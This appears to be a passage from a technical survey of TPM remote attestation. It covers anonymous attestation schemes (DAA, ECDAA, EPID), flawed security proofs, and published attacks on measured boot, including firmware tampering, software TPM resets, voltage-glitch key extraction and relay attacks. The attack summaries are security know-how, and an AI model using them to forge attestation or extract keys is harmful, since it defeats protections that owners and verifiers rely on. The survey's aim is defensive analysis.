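1. **Commit.** The host sends a point P1 that belongs to the disguised credential, and data from which the TPM derives a base J. The TPM picks a secret random number r and returns the pseudonym K = [f]J, the points L = [r]J and E = [r]P1, and a counter value.
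2. **Sign.** The host sends the counter value and the digest P of what it wants signed. The TPM picks a random number k, computes the challenge T = H(k || P) and returns k and s = r + Tf, reduced modulo the number of points in the group.

The TPM must never use the same r twice. With f = 3 and r = 7, the challenge 2 gives s = 13 and the challenge 5 gives s = 22. Anyone who sees both can divide the difference in s, 9, by the difference in the challenges, 3, to get f. The TPM therefore allows only one signature per counter value. To save memory, it may recompute r from the counter and a secret, and store only one bit to show whether a value is still unused.

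An ECDAA key can sign a quote directly. When it does, the TPM blanks the field that names the signing key, because a fixed name would make the signatures linkable. But the Trusted Computing Group expects people to use ECDAA mostly to certify other TPM keys, which the 2004 scheme could also do.

### Proofs that did not hold

Several of the security proofs published for these schemes were wrong. Smyth and colleagues list some of the failures. Li found that one pairing scheme from 2008 did not link signatures under a basename as it should. A later variant by Chen let an attacker forge signatures. Chen, Morrissey and Smart found that a malicious host could extract f under the original RSA scheme if the hardware did not control the stages of the protocol. TPMs do control them, so that attack matters only for other devices.

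A proof also depends on its security model, the formal statement of what an attacker may do and what the scheme must prevent. In early 2016, Camenisch and others showed that the existing models for DAA missed some requirements. They also found flaws in schemes that rely on the LRSW assumption, which is roughly that nobody can use credentials for some secrets to make a credential for a new one.

Camenisch, Drijvers and Lehmann (2016), in *Anonymous Attestation Using the Strong Diffie Hellman Assumption Revisited*, examined the other main family of schemes, which assume that someone who sees P, [x]P, [x²]P and so on, up to some power q, cannot find a number c together with the point [1/(x + c)]P. They found errors in the proofs of several such schemes, concluded that no existing one could be proved secure in the better model, and offered a new scheme with a proof. An error in a proof does not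 provide a way to forge signatures, but it removes the main reason to believe that they cannot be forged.

### Two faults in the TPM's commands

The TPM 2.0 commands themselves had problems, whichever scheme the host built on them. In 2017, *One TPM to Bind Them All*, by Camenisch, Chen and colleagues, described two faults and proposed a corrected interface.

The first fault affected the proof that signatures cannot be forged. In the original version of Sign, the TPM did not add a random number k to the challenge. The proof requires imitating the TPM without knowing f, by choosing the challenge in advance and making the hash function return it for the right message. But a host could hash many messages with the same output of Commit before choosing which signature to complete. With n such messages, the imitation works only one time in n, so the proof fails.

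Xi and colleagues had suggested that the TPM add a fresh random number when it signs. This makes a proof possible but creates a hidden channel, because a compromised TPM could choose a "random" number that encodes its identity or part of its key without the host noticing. In the 2017 design, the TPM commits to its number by sending the host a hash of it. The host then picks a second number, and the signature uses a combination of the two, so neither side controls the result.

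The second fault let the host use the TPM to multiply any point by f. With f = 3, r = 7 and the challenge 2, the TPM's answer is s = 13. If the host gives Commit a point that is 5 times P1's generator, it gets back E = 35. The host computes 13 × 5 = 65, subtracts 35 and divides by 2 to get 15, which is f times its chosen point. It can feed each result back in to obtain multiples by f², f³ and so on, which known methods use to find f faster. On a 256-bit curve of the kind ECDAA uses, the work can fall from about 2^128 steps to about 2^85.

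This is still far too much work for an ordinary attacker, but the fault also harms privacy directly. An anonymous signature contains a random point and its multiple by f. An attacker who takes over a computer can have the TPM multiply the points from old signatures by f and check which results match the multiples in those signatures. This identifies which anonymous signatures the computer made before the attack.

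Camenisch and colleagues proposed that Commit should accept only a label and hash it to a point itself, so that the host could no longer choose a point whose multiple would be useful to it. Existing LRSW schemes did not work with this rule because their TPM has to use a point the issuer made. The 2017 paper therefore also contains a new way to issue LRSW credentials.

Camenisch and colleagues reported that the TCG had already adopted some of the changes by then and was reviewing the others, but they did not say which. One of the changes appears in the TCG's *Errata for TCG Trusted Platform Module Library Specification Version 2.0 Revision 1.16* (2026), which adds the random value k to the challenge "to allow a security proof". The change dates from 2019 or earlier, since that year's specification already contains k and records changes to ECDAA signing in revisions 135 and 136.

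The rest can be inferred by comparing the 2019 text with the proposal. In the 2019 text, the TPM alone chooses k, so a tampered TPM can still use the hidden channel. Commit still accepts a point chosen by the host, so the calculation that gave 15 still works. By 2019, the TCG had repaired the proof of unforgeability but left both privacy problems in place.

The corrected schemes were used outside the TPM specifications. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that writes standards for signing in without passwords, builds on both the 2016 scheme and the 2017 work in its *FIDO ECDAA Algorithm* (2022).

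### Revoking a signer without knowing its key

DAA's rogue list cannot stop a thief who extracts a device's secret and keeps it private, and named bases make honest users' signatures linkable. Ernie Brickell and Jiangtao Li designed Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID) to avoid both problems. As *Enhanced Privacy ID from Bilinear Pairing* explains, a revocation manager can exclude a device using a signature the device has made, while other users stay anonymous.

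Each signature contains a random base and its pseudonym. The manager revokes a signer by putting the pair from one of its signatures on a list. Everyone who signs afterwards must prove in zero knowledge, for each pair on the list, that their secret would have given a different pseudonym with that base. Suppose the list contains the base 4 and the pseudonym 18, from the example modulo 23. A device with f = 5 would have produced 12, so it can prove that it did not make the signature. The device with f = 3 cannot prove this, so verifiers reject it, even though nobody has learned its secret.

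Signing with EPID, however, takes longer as the list grows, because the signer does much of the extra work. With DAA's rogue list, the verifier does that work.

By 2017, Intel had put EPID into its chipsets and processors and recommended it as the industry standard for connected devices, according to Camenisch and colleagues. Aranha (2017) lists it among the pairing schemes in practical use, as the remote attestation method for SGX, Intel's system for running code in protected areas of memory. EPID therefore had a large manufacturer that supplied the hardware and wanted the signatures, an advantage the TPM version of DAA never had to the same degree.

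### Optional on PCs

Chip makers built DAA into millions of TPMs, but few people seem to have used it. Smyth and colleagues cite a 2011 estimate that more than 500 million computers contained a TPM 1.2, for which the RSA scheme was mandatory. They also cite Martin's 2008 claim that only 5% of TPMs had been turned on, and suspect that far fewer were in active use. The TCG acknowledged that one cause was the policy of requiring users to enable the TPM themselves, which had held back development.

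The TCG later stopped requiring DAA on PCs. The *TCG PC Client Platform TPM Profile Specification for TPM 2.0* (2025), a draft of version 1.07, records that version 1.05 made ECDAA optional, along with its elliptic curve and the Commit command. A manufacturer can therefore sell a PC with a conforming TPM that cannot make anonymous signatures. The change history gives no reason for making ECDAA optional.

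Speed is unlikely to be the reason. The scheme in *Direct Anonymous Attestation With Optimal TPM Signing Efficiency* uses existing TPM 2.0 commands and takes about 144 milliseconds per signature with an Infineon chip and a laptop, or 65 milliseconds if the laptop does part of the work in advance.

A more plausible explanation, though only an inference, is that the main customers for attestation do not want anonymity. A company that checks laptops before admitting them to its network wants to know which laptop is connecting. A cloud customer who checks a rented server does not need the server to be anonymous. The people who would gain from DAA are private users who deal with many websites, but they neither choose the TPM's features nor run the verifiers. DAA also needs issuers, and a manufacturer has little reason to run one if no verifier asks for its credentials.

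### Attestation keys for the quantum era

A large quantum computer could find m from [m]P. Each ECDAA signature contains a base and its multiple by the TPM's secret f, so anyone who had stored signatures could recover f from each and sort them by TPM. An issuer that had stored the value Q it received when each TPM joined could then match the signatures to endorsement keys. Replacing ECDAA later would not protect signatures already collected.

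The TCG has started to replace the other keys. The Trusted Computing Group's *New computing specification implements PQC measures to protect users from quantum attacks* (2026) announced in March that version 185 of the TPM 2.0 library supports two algorithms designed to resist quantum computers. Endorsement keys can use ML-KEM, which lets two parties agree on a secret, and attestation keys can use ML-DSA, a signature algorithm. The draft PC profile of December 2025 already includes object sizes for both.

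ML-DSA is an ordinary signature scheme with a fixed public key. Anyone can link signatures made with the same key, so it does not provide the anonymity that ECDAA does. The manual page *tpm2_commit(1)*, from the widely available TPM programs tpm2-tools, lists ECDAA as the only anonymous scheme that the Commit command supports.

A user who wants quantum-resistant quotes that do not reveal the TPM's identity would therefore probably have to go back to a privacy CA. The CA could send its challenge to an ML-KEM endorsement key and certify ML-DSA attestation keys.

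## Where boot measurements fail or mislead, 2007 to 2026

A privacy CA's certificate or a DAA signature shows that a genuine TPM holds the key behind a quote. Neither shows that the register values in the quote describe what the computer actually ran. In 2007, Kauer, in *OSLO*, set out three conditions that the record has to meet:

- Nobody can replace the first code that runs after a reset and starts the measuring.
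- Nobody can reset the PCRs without handing control to trusted code.
- The computer hashes every piece of code before running it.

Kauer found products on the market that broke each of them.

### The first measuring code

Only code signed by the manufacturer is supposed to replace the core root of trust for measurement. Kauer found that the firmware updater on an HP nx6325, a business laptop with a TPM 1.2, did not check signatures. Changing one bit in the firmware's TPM driver stopped the firmware from sending measurements to the TPM. The TPM's registers were still in their power-on state when the boot loader ran, so later software could have filled them with measurements matching any boot sequence.

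*BIOS Chronomancy* (Butterworth, Kallenberg and colleagues, 2013) showed that, on a Dell Latitude E6400, a 51-byte change to the first measuring code (the root of trust) made it send the TPM the measurement of clean firmware, whatever the firmware contained. Another piece of malware survived attempts to reinstall clean firmware. An attacker must be able to write to the firmware chip, and every such root of trust the researchers had seen was in rewritable firmware. Their repair has the measuring code compute a checksum that altered code can fake only by doing extra work, which causes a detectable delay.

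Newer processors put their first code in read-only memory. *faulTPM* (Jacob, Werling and colleagues, 2023) describes how recent AMD processors start in a small security processor, whose permanent code checks the key that signs the rest of its firmware. Malware can't rewrite the permanent code, but AMD also can't fix a flaw in it on Zen 1 and Zen+ chips. On Zen 2 and Zen 3, an attacker who opens the case can make the check accept a false key by briefly lowering the supply voltage at the right moment.

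### Code that runs unmeasured

Kauer also found gaps in the chain in all three publicly available boot loaders with TPM support. A version of LILO from Dartmouth College hashed the main part of the Linux kernel file but not the setup code at its start, which also ran. IBM Japan's version of GRUB read the kernel once to run it and again to hash it, so an attacker who controlled the disk or the network could supply a different file each time. TrustedGRUB had fixed this by hashing data as it read it, but it never recorded its own code when it started from a hard disk.

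Kauer proposed starting the chain of trust late, from a dynamic root of trust, which removes the main firmware, the add-in cards' code and the boot loader from the chain. Kauer's program for doing this, OSLO, has 1,534 lines of code, compared with about 19,600 for GRUB. Security still depends on the firmware, because it supplies hardware tables and the code for system management mode, which runs with more privilege than the operating system.

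Measurements of a late-started program can have gaps too. In *A Bad Dream* (2018), Han, Shin and colleagues studied tboot, a widely used open-source program for late starts on Intel processors. The processor measured tboot's code but not its writable data, which included the addresses of functions that tboot would call. Someone with full control of the operating system could change those addresses and take over when the computer woke from sleep. The researchers used this to forge the values in the late-start registers on four machines, two with TPM 1.2 and two with TPM 2.0. The tboot project accepted their patch.

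### Resetting the TPM alone

In the toy example, an altered boot loader left the register at 2 instead of 96. An attacker who can reset the register to 0 without restarting the computer can restore 96 by submitting 12, 30 and 5, the numbers recorded in the event log from a healthy start-up.

In 2004, Kauer found a TPM 1.1 chip that software could reset through a control bit meant for maintenance. Kauer could reset other TPMs, which had no such bit, electrically through the bus that connects them to the computer. The electrical reset requires physical access, and the TCG does not claim to protect against hardware attacks.

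Han and colleagues reported a flaw in 2018 that can be exploited with software alone, if that software already controls the operating system. A TPM loses power when a PC goes into its ordinary sleep state, so the operating system should first tell the TPM to save its registers. On waking, the firmware has the TPM restore them. A compromised operating system can skip the save, leaving nothing to restore. A TPM 1.2 then goes into failure mode until the next full reset. Under the TPM 2.0 specification, the module would return an error and then accept a fresh start with cleared registers. The specification left "corrective action" to the first measuring code without defining it.

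| Standard | Machines tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| TPM 2.0 | Intel NUC5i5MYHE and Compute Stick, Dell Optiplex 7040, Gigabyte Q170M-MK and H170-D3HP, ASUS Q170M-C | Software could reset the TPM on all six |
| TPM 1.2 | Lenovo X1 Carbon and ThinkCentre M93p, Dell Optiplex 7040, HP Z840, Gigabyte H170-D3HP | Software could not reset the TPM on any of the five |

The Dell and one of the Gigabyte boards appear in both rows because, with the same firmware version, each was vulnerable with a TPM 2.0 and safe with a TPM 1.2. This suggests that the problem lies more in the specification than in careless manufacturing. On the other Gigabyte board, the reset worked but the forgery failed. Its firmware listed two events in the log without extending them into the registers, so an exact replay of the log produced the wrong values.

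The reset count in a quote would probably not expose the attack, since an ordinary reboot also raises the count. Owners can disable the sleep state to prevent the attack. Han and colleagues wanted the TCG to require failure mode in TPM 2.0 too, which would also mean updating the TPMs' firmware. In the meantime, each PC maker had to patch its products, and Intel and Dell were working on patches when the paper appeared. MITRE's *CVE-2018-6622*, the public record of the flaw, covers every firmware maker that adopted "a certain realistic interpretation" of an obscure passage in the specification, but lists no products.

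A verifier can't tell whether a machine is safe just from knowing that it has a TPM 2.0. Han's group released *Napper*, a tool that tests computers with separate TPM chips or Intel's firmware TPM, and presented it in 2019. In 2026, Lacko and Švenda still cited TPM resets as a reason not to rely on the event log alone.

### Taking the keys out

The attacks described so far feed false values to an uncompromised TPM. Someone who has extracted the attestation key can sign any values without using the TPM.

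Jacob and colleagues showed in 2023 that an attacker with physical access can extract the entire contents of the firmware TPMs in AMD's Zen 2 and Zen 3 processors. These TPMs run on the security processor and keep their long-term data, encrypted, on the motherboard's firmware chip. The encryption keys are derived from a secret unique to each processor. The researchers disturbed the voltage to run their own code on the security processor, obtained a value derived from that secret and used it to decrypt the data. They attacked a Lenovo Ideapad 5 Pro laptop and an Asrock desktop board with two different processors. With practice, they could attack a new machine in two to three hours, using equipment that cost less than $200.

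The processor's secret never changes, so an attacker needs to extract it only once. They could do this before the laptop reaches its owner, and afterwards would need only a copy of the firmware chip's contents and about 15 minutes.

Jacob and colleagues used the extracted data to unlock a BitLocker disk whose key the TPM should have released only for the right PCR values. They did not forge a quote, but they had the TPM's complete state. Someone with that state could probably sign false quotes, or pass a privacy CA's check with the genuine endorsement key.

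No firmware update can repair these processors, because any new secret the firmware could use would be open to the same attack. Jacob and colleagues expected a hardware repair in the next processor generation at the earliest. Intel had already added circuits that detect such voltage changes. Software flaws are easier to fix. Earlier researchers had found that the time an Intel firmware TPM and an STMicroelectronics TPM chip took to sign depended on their secret keys, and both companies issued updates.

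Jacob and colleagues recommend a separate TPM chip for protecting private keys because they knew of no attack that had extracted the full state of one. But such a chip sends data over a bus on the motherboard, where an attacker can record a disk key as the TPM releases it.

### A genuine answer from the wrong machine

*Bootstrapping Trust in a “Trusted” Platform* (Parno, 2008) described a "cuckoo attack", which could deceive a verifier without breaking the target computer's TPM. Malware on the target passes the verifier's challenge to a second computer that the attacker owns. That computer runs the approved software and has a genuine TPM, so it returns a valid quote with a fresh nonce. The manufacturer's certificate shows that the key belongs to some TPM, but not which computer contains it.

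Parno made the case in formal logic and did not test particular machines. He also explained why two obvious defences fail. Cutting the network connection does not help if the attacker has extracted the key from the second TPM and given it to the malware. Timing the reply does not help either, because TPMs are slow and their speed varies. An average TPM in 2008 took long enough to make a signature for light to circle the earth about four times, so the verifier cannot rely on a late reply to reveal that the request was relayed to the second TPM.

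The verifier has to identify the computer's TPM from a source that malware can't alter. Parno's suggestions include printing a hash of the TPM's key on the computer's case and wiring a port directly to the TPM. A company can get much the same assurance by recording each laptop's endorsement key before handing out the laptop.

This repair conflicts with the anonymity that the privacy CA and DAA provide. Both check only that a TPM is genuine, so the attacker's second computer, which has a genuine TPM, passes either check. A DAA pseudonym under a named base would reveal a change of TPM between visits, but it can't show that the right TPM answered on the first visit.

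Forwarding is still a problem. *PRA-TLS* (2026), a design for attesting client applications, warns that a verifier that checks only the authenticity of the evidence and the measurements may accept a malicious application. The design requires evidence tied to the specific machine and application in the session.

*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) deals with the same problem in confidential virtual machines, which the processor encrypts so that the cloud operator's software can't read them. The processor's attestation shows what code such a machine started, but not where the processor is. An operator could run the machine on hardware in its own possession and physically attack that hardware. Researchers had recently extracted attestation keys from Intel processors through physical access, and some such attacks need less than $1,000 of equipment. Intel and AMD both exclude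 these attacks from their threat models.

The proposed repair combines the processor's attestation with a quote from a TPM whose endorsement key the cloud provider has certified. Many measurements in the two should agree, so the verifier can compare them and reject evidence assembled from different machines. PCR 0 alone is not enough to tell machines apart, because many share the same firmware. Rezabek and colleagues built a prototype on Intel servers in Google Cloud. They assume that the provider will not attack its own data centre, because the damage to its reputation would outweigh any gain.

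One example is an AI company that processes customers' confidential data on rented servers. A quote would reassure those customers only if it proved that the approved software was running inside a particular provider's data centre. Approved measurements alone would not rule out forwarding or key extraction, and the company operating the service has the most opportunity to do either.

### Software that changes after its measurement

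The Trusted Computing Group's definition of attestation refers to the software a device is running, but a PCR only records what the software was when the computer measured it. In *TOCTOU, Traps, and Trusted Computing*, Bratus, D’Cunha and colleagues (2008) exploited this difference by changing code and constant data in memory after measurement, which left the PCRs unchanged. The attack required sufficient privileges on the machine. They proposed using the processor's memory management unit, which controls access to memory, to detect such changes as they happen.

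The limitation remains in current systems. *TPM-Attest* (2026) proposes using TPM evidence to detect cheating in online games on Linux. The system uses the kernel's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA), which hashes files when programs start or load them. Tests confirmed that it does not detect code injected into a running program.

One partial repair is to measure again at intervals. *PDRIMA* (2025) does this for the protected environment on ARM processors, and can block a component whose hash has changed. It covers only the parts of a program that should stay constant, so it misses attacks that alter only the program's working data. It may also miss an attack that begins and ends between two checks. To prevent a compromised program from falsifying its own later measurements, *Extending Layered Attestation into ARM Application Run-Times* (2026) keeps the measuring code and its records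 in memory that the rest of the program can't change.

### What TPMSpy recorded

All of these attacks assume that the computer otherwise measures what its documentation describes. Lacko and Švenda tested that assumption for systemd, the software that starts services on most major Linux distributions. Their tool, TPMSpy, sits between a virtual machine and a software TPM and records every command and reply. Malware inside the virtual machine can't edit the trace because TPMSpy records it from outside.

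They started NixOS, a Linux distribution, 1,000 times with each systemd version from 245 to 258, released between 2020 and 2025. They repeated the starts to check that values and their order stayed the same each time. They also recorded Ubuntu 24, Fedora 41 to 43 and Windows 11. The tracing had no measurable effect on start-up time in ten runs of Fedora 43.

For early boot, the traces matched the event logs. But the measurements that Linux makes later are recorded elsewhere:

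| Measurements | PCR | Where the entries are |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware, boot loader, kernel and its first file system | Mainly 0 to 9, early entries in 11 | The platform's event log |
| Files measured by IMA | 10 | A separate file provided by the kernel |
| Later stages of start-up, recorded by systemd | 11 | systemd's own log file; before version 255, only its general journal |
| Machine identity and, if enabled, the disk encryption key | 15 | The same places as for systemd's PCR 11 entries |

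A verifier that collects only the platform's event log will therefore reject machines that have not been tampered with. In the toy example, if the kernel's 5 is in a different file, replaying 12 and 30 gives 13, while the quote contains 96. A verifier configured to collect the other files can replay them like any other log. Lacko and Švenda say that keeping events in separate files prevents reliable attestation, but this is true only for a verifier without that configuration.

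The documentation was also incomplete. systemd's boot loader began measuring the kernel's command line in 2016, but the manual did not mention it until version 248, in 2021. On Fedora 43 with a unified kernel image, which packs the kernel and its first file system into one file, the researchers expected a measurement in PCR 12 based on the manual, but it did not appear. On Windows 11 they saw a distinct pattern in PCRs 11 to 14, but Microsoft's documentation was not specific enough to check it against.

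TPMSpy can't detect a component that the computer never measured. If a rogue program runs between the boot loader and the kernel and nothing measures it, the TPM receives no command for it. The trace and the log both contain 12, 30 and 5, and the register holds 96, so all three agree even though none of them reflects the rogue program. To find the gap, someone has to know from another source what ran. Lacko and Švenda suggest analysing the source code to work out which measurements ought to appear, or checking that the computer measures everything it loads into memory.

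Their results are also weak evidence about any particular laptop, because the virtual machines did not run the closed firmware that PC makers install, and the researchers did not try to interpret PCRs 0 to 7.

### Keeping known-good values current

A software update can change which registers a computer uses, as well as the hashes a verifier should expect. Version 251 of systemd moved the command-line measurement from PCR 8 to PCR 12. Linux began recording its first file system in PCR 9 with kernel 5.17, so the entry appeared on NixOS when it moved from kernel 5.15 to 6.1 in February 2023. A verifier using the previous month's list would have found an unexplained measurement on a healthy machine. Fedora and Ubuntu use different boot loaders from the one in the NixOS tests, and fill PCRs 8 and 14 instead.

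Firmware measurements are harder to predict, because few manufacturers document what their firmware measures, and some firmware departs from the specification. Besides the Gigabyte board that logged events without extending them, Han and colleagues found a Lenovo desktop that marked the end of the firmware's measurements with the wrong separator value. A verifier that computes its expected values from the specification would reject both machines, even though neither fault is an attack.

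The form of the list can reduce the work slightly. *PDRIMA* stores a minimum acceptable version beside each component's expected hash, so it can refuse old releases with known vulnerabilities. However, the signed list is built into the system's kernel image, which suggests that changing the list requires a new image.

BitLocker doesn't need a list of acceptable PCR values, which helps to explain how measured boot reached ordinary PCs. Windows 11 turns it on by default if the computer has an active TPM and the user sets it up with a Microsoft account. BitLocker locks the disk key to the values that PCRs 0, 2, 4 and 11 hold at that moment, and asks for a recovery key if they later differ, so nobody has to know what the values mean. A remote verifier could do the same by accepting whatever values a computer first reports, but a computer that was already compromised would pass every later check.
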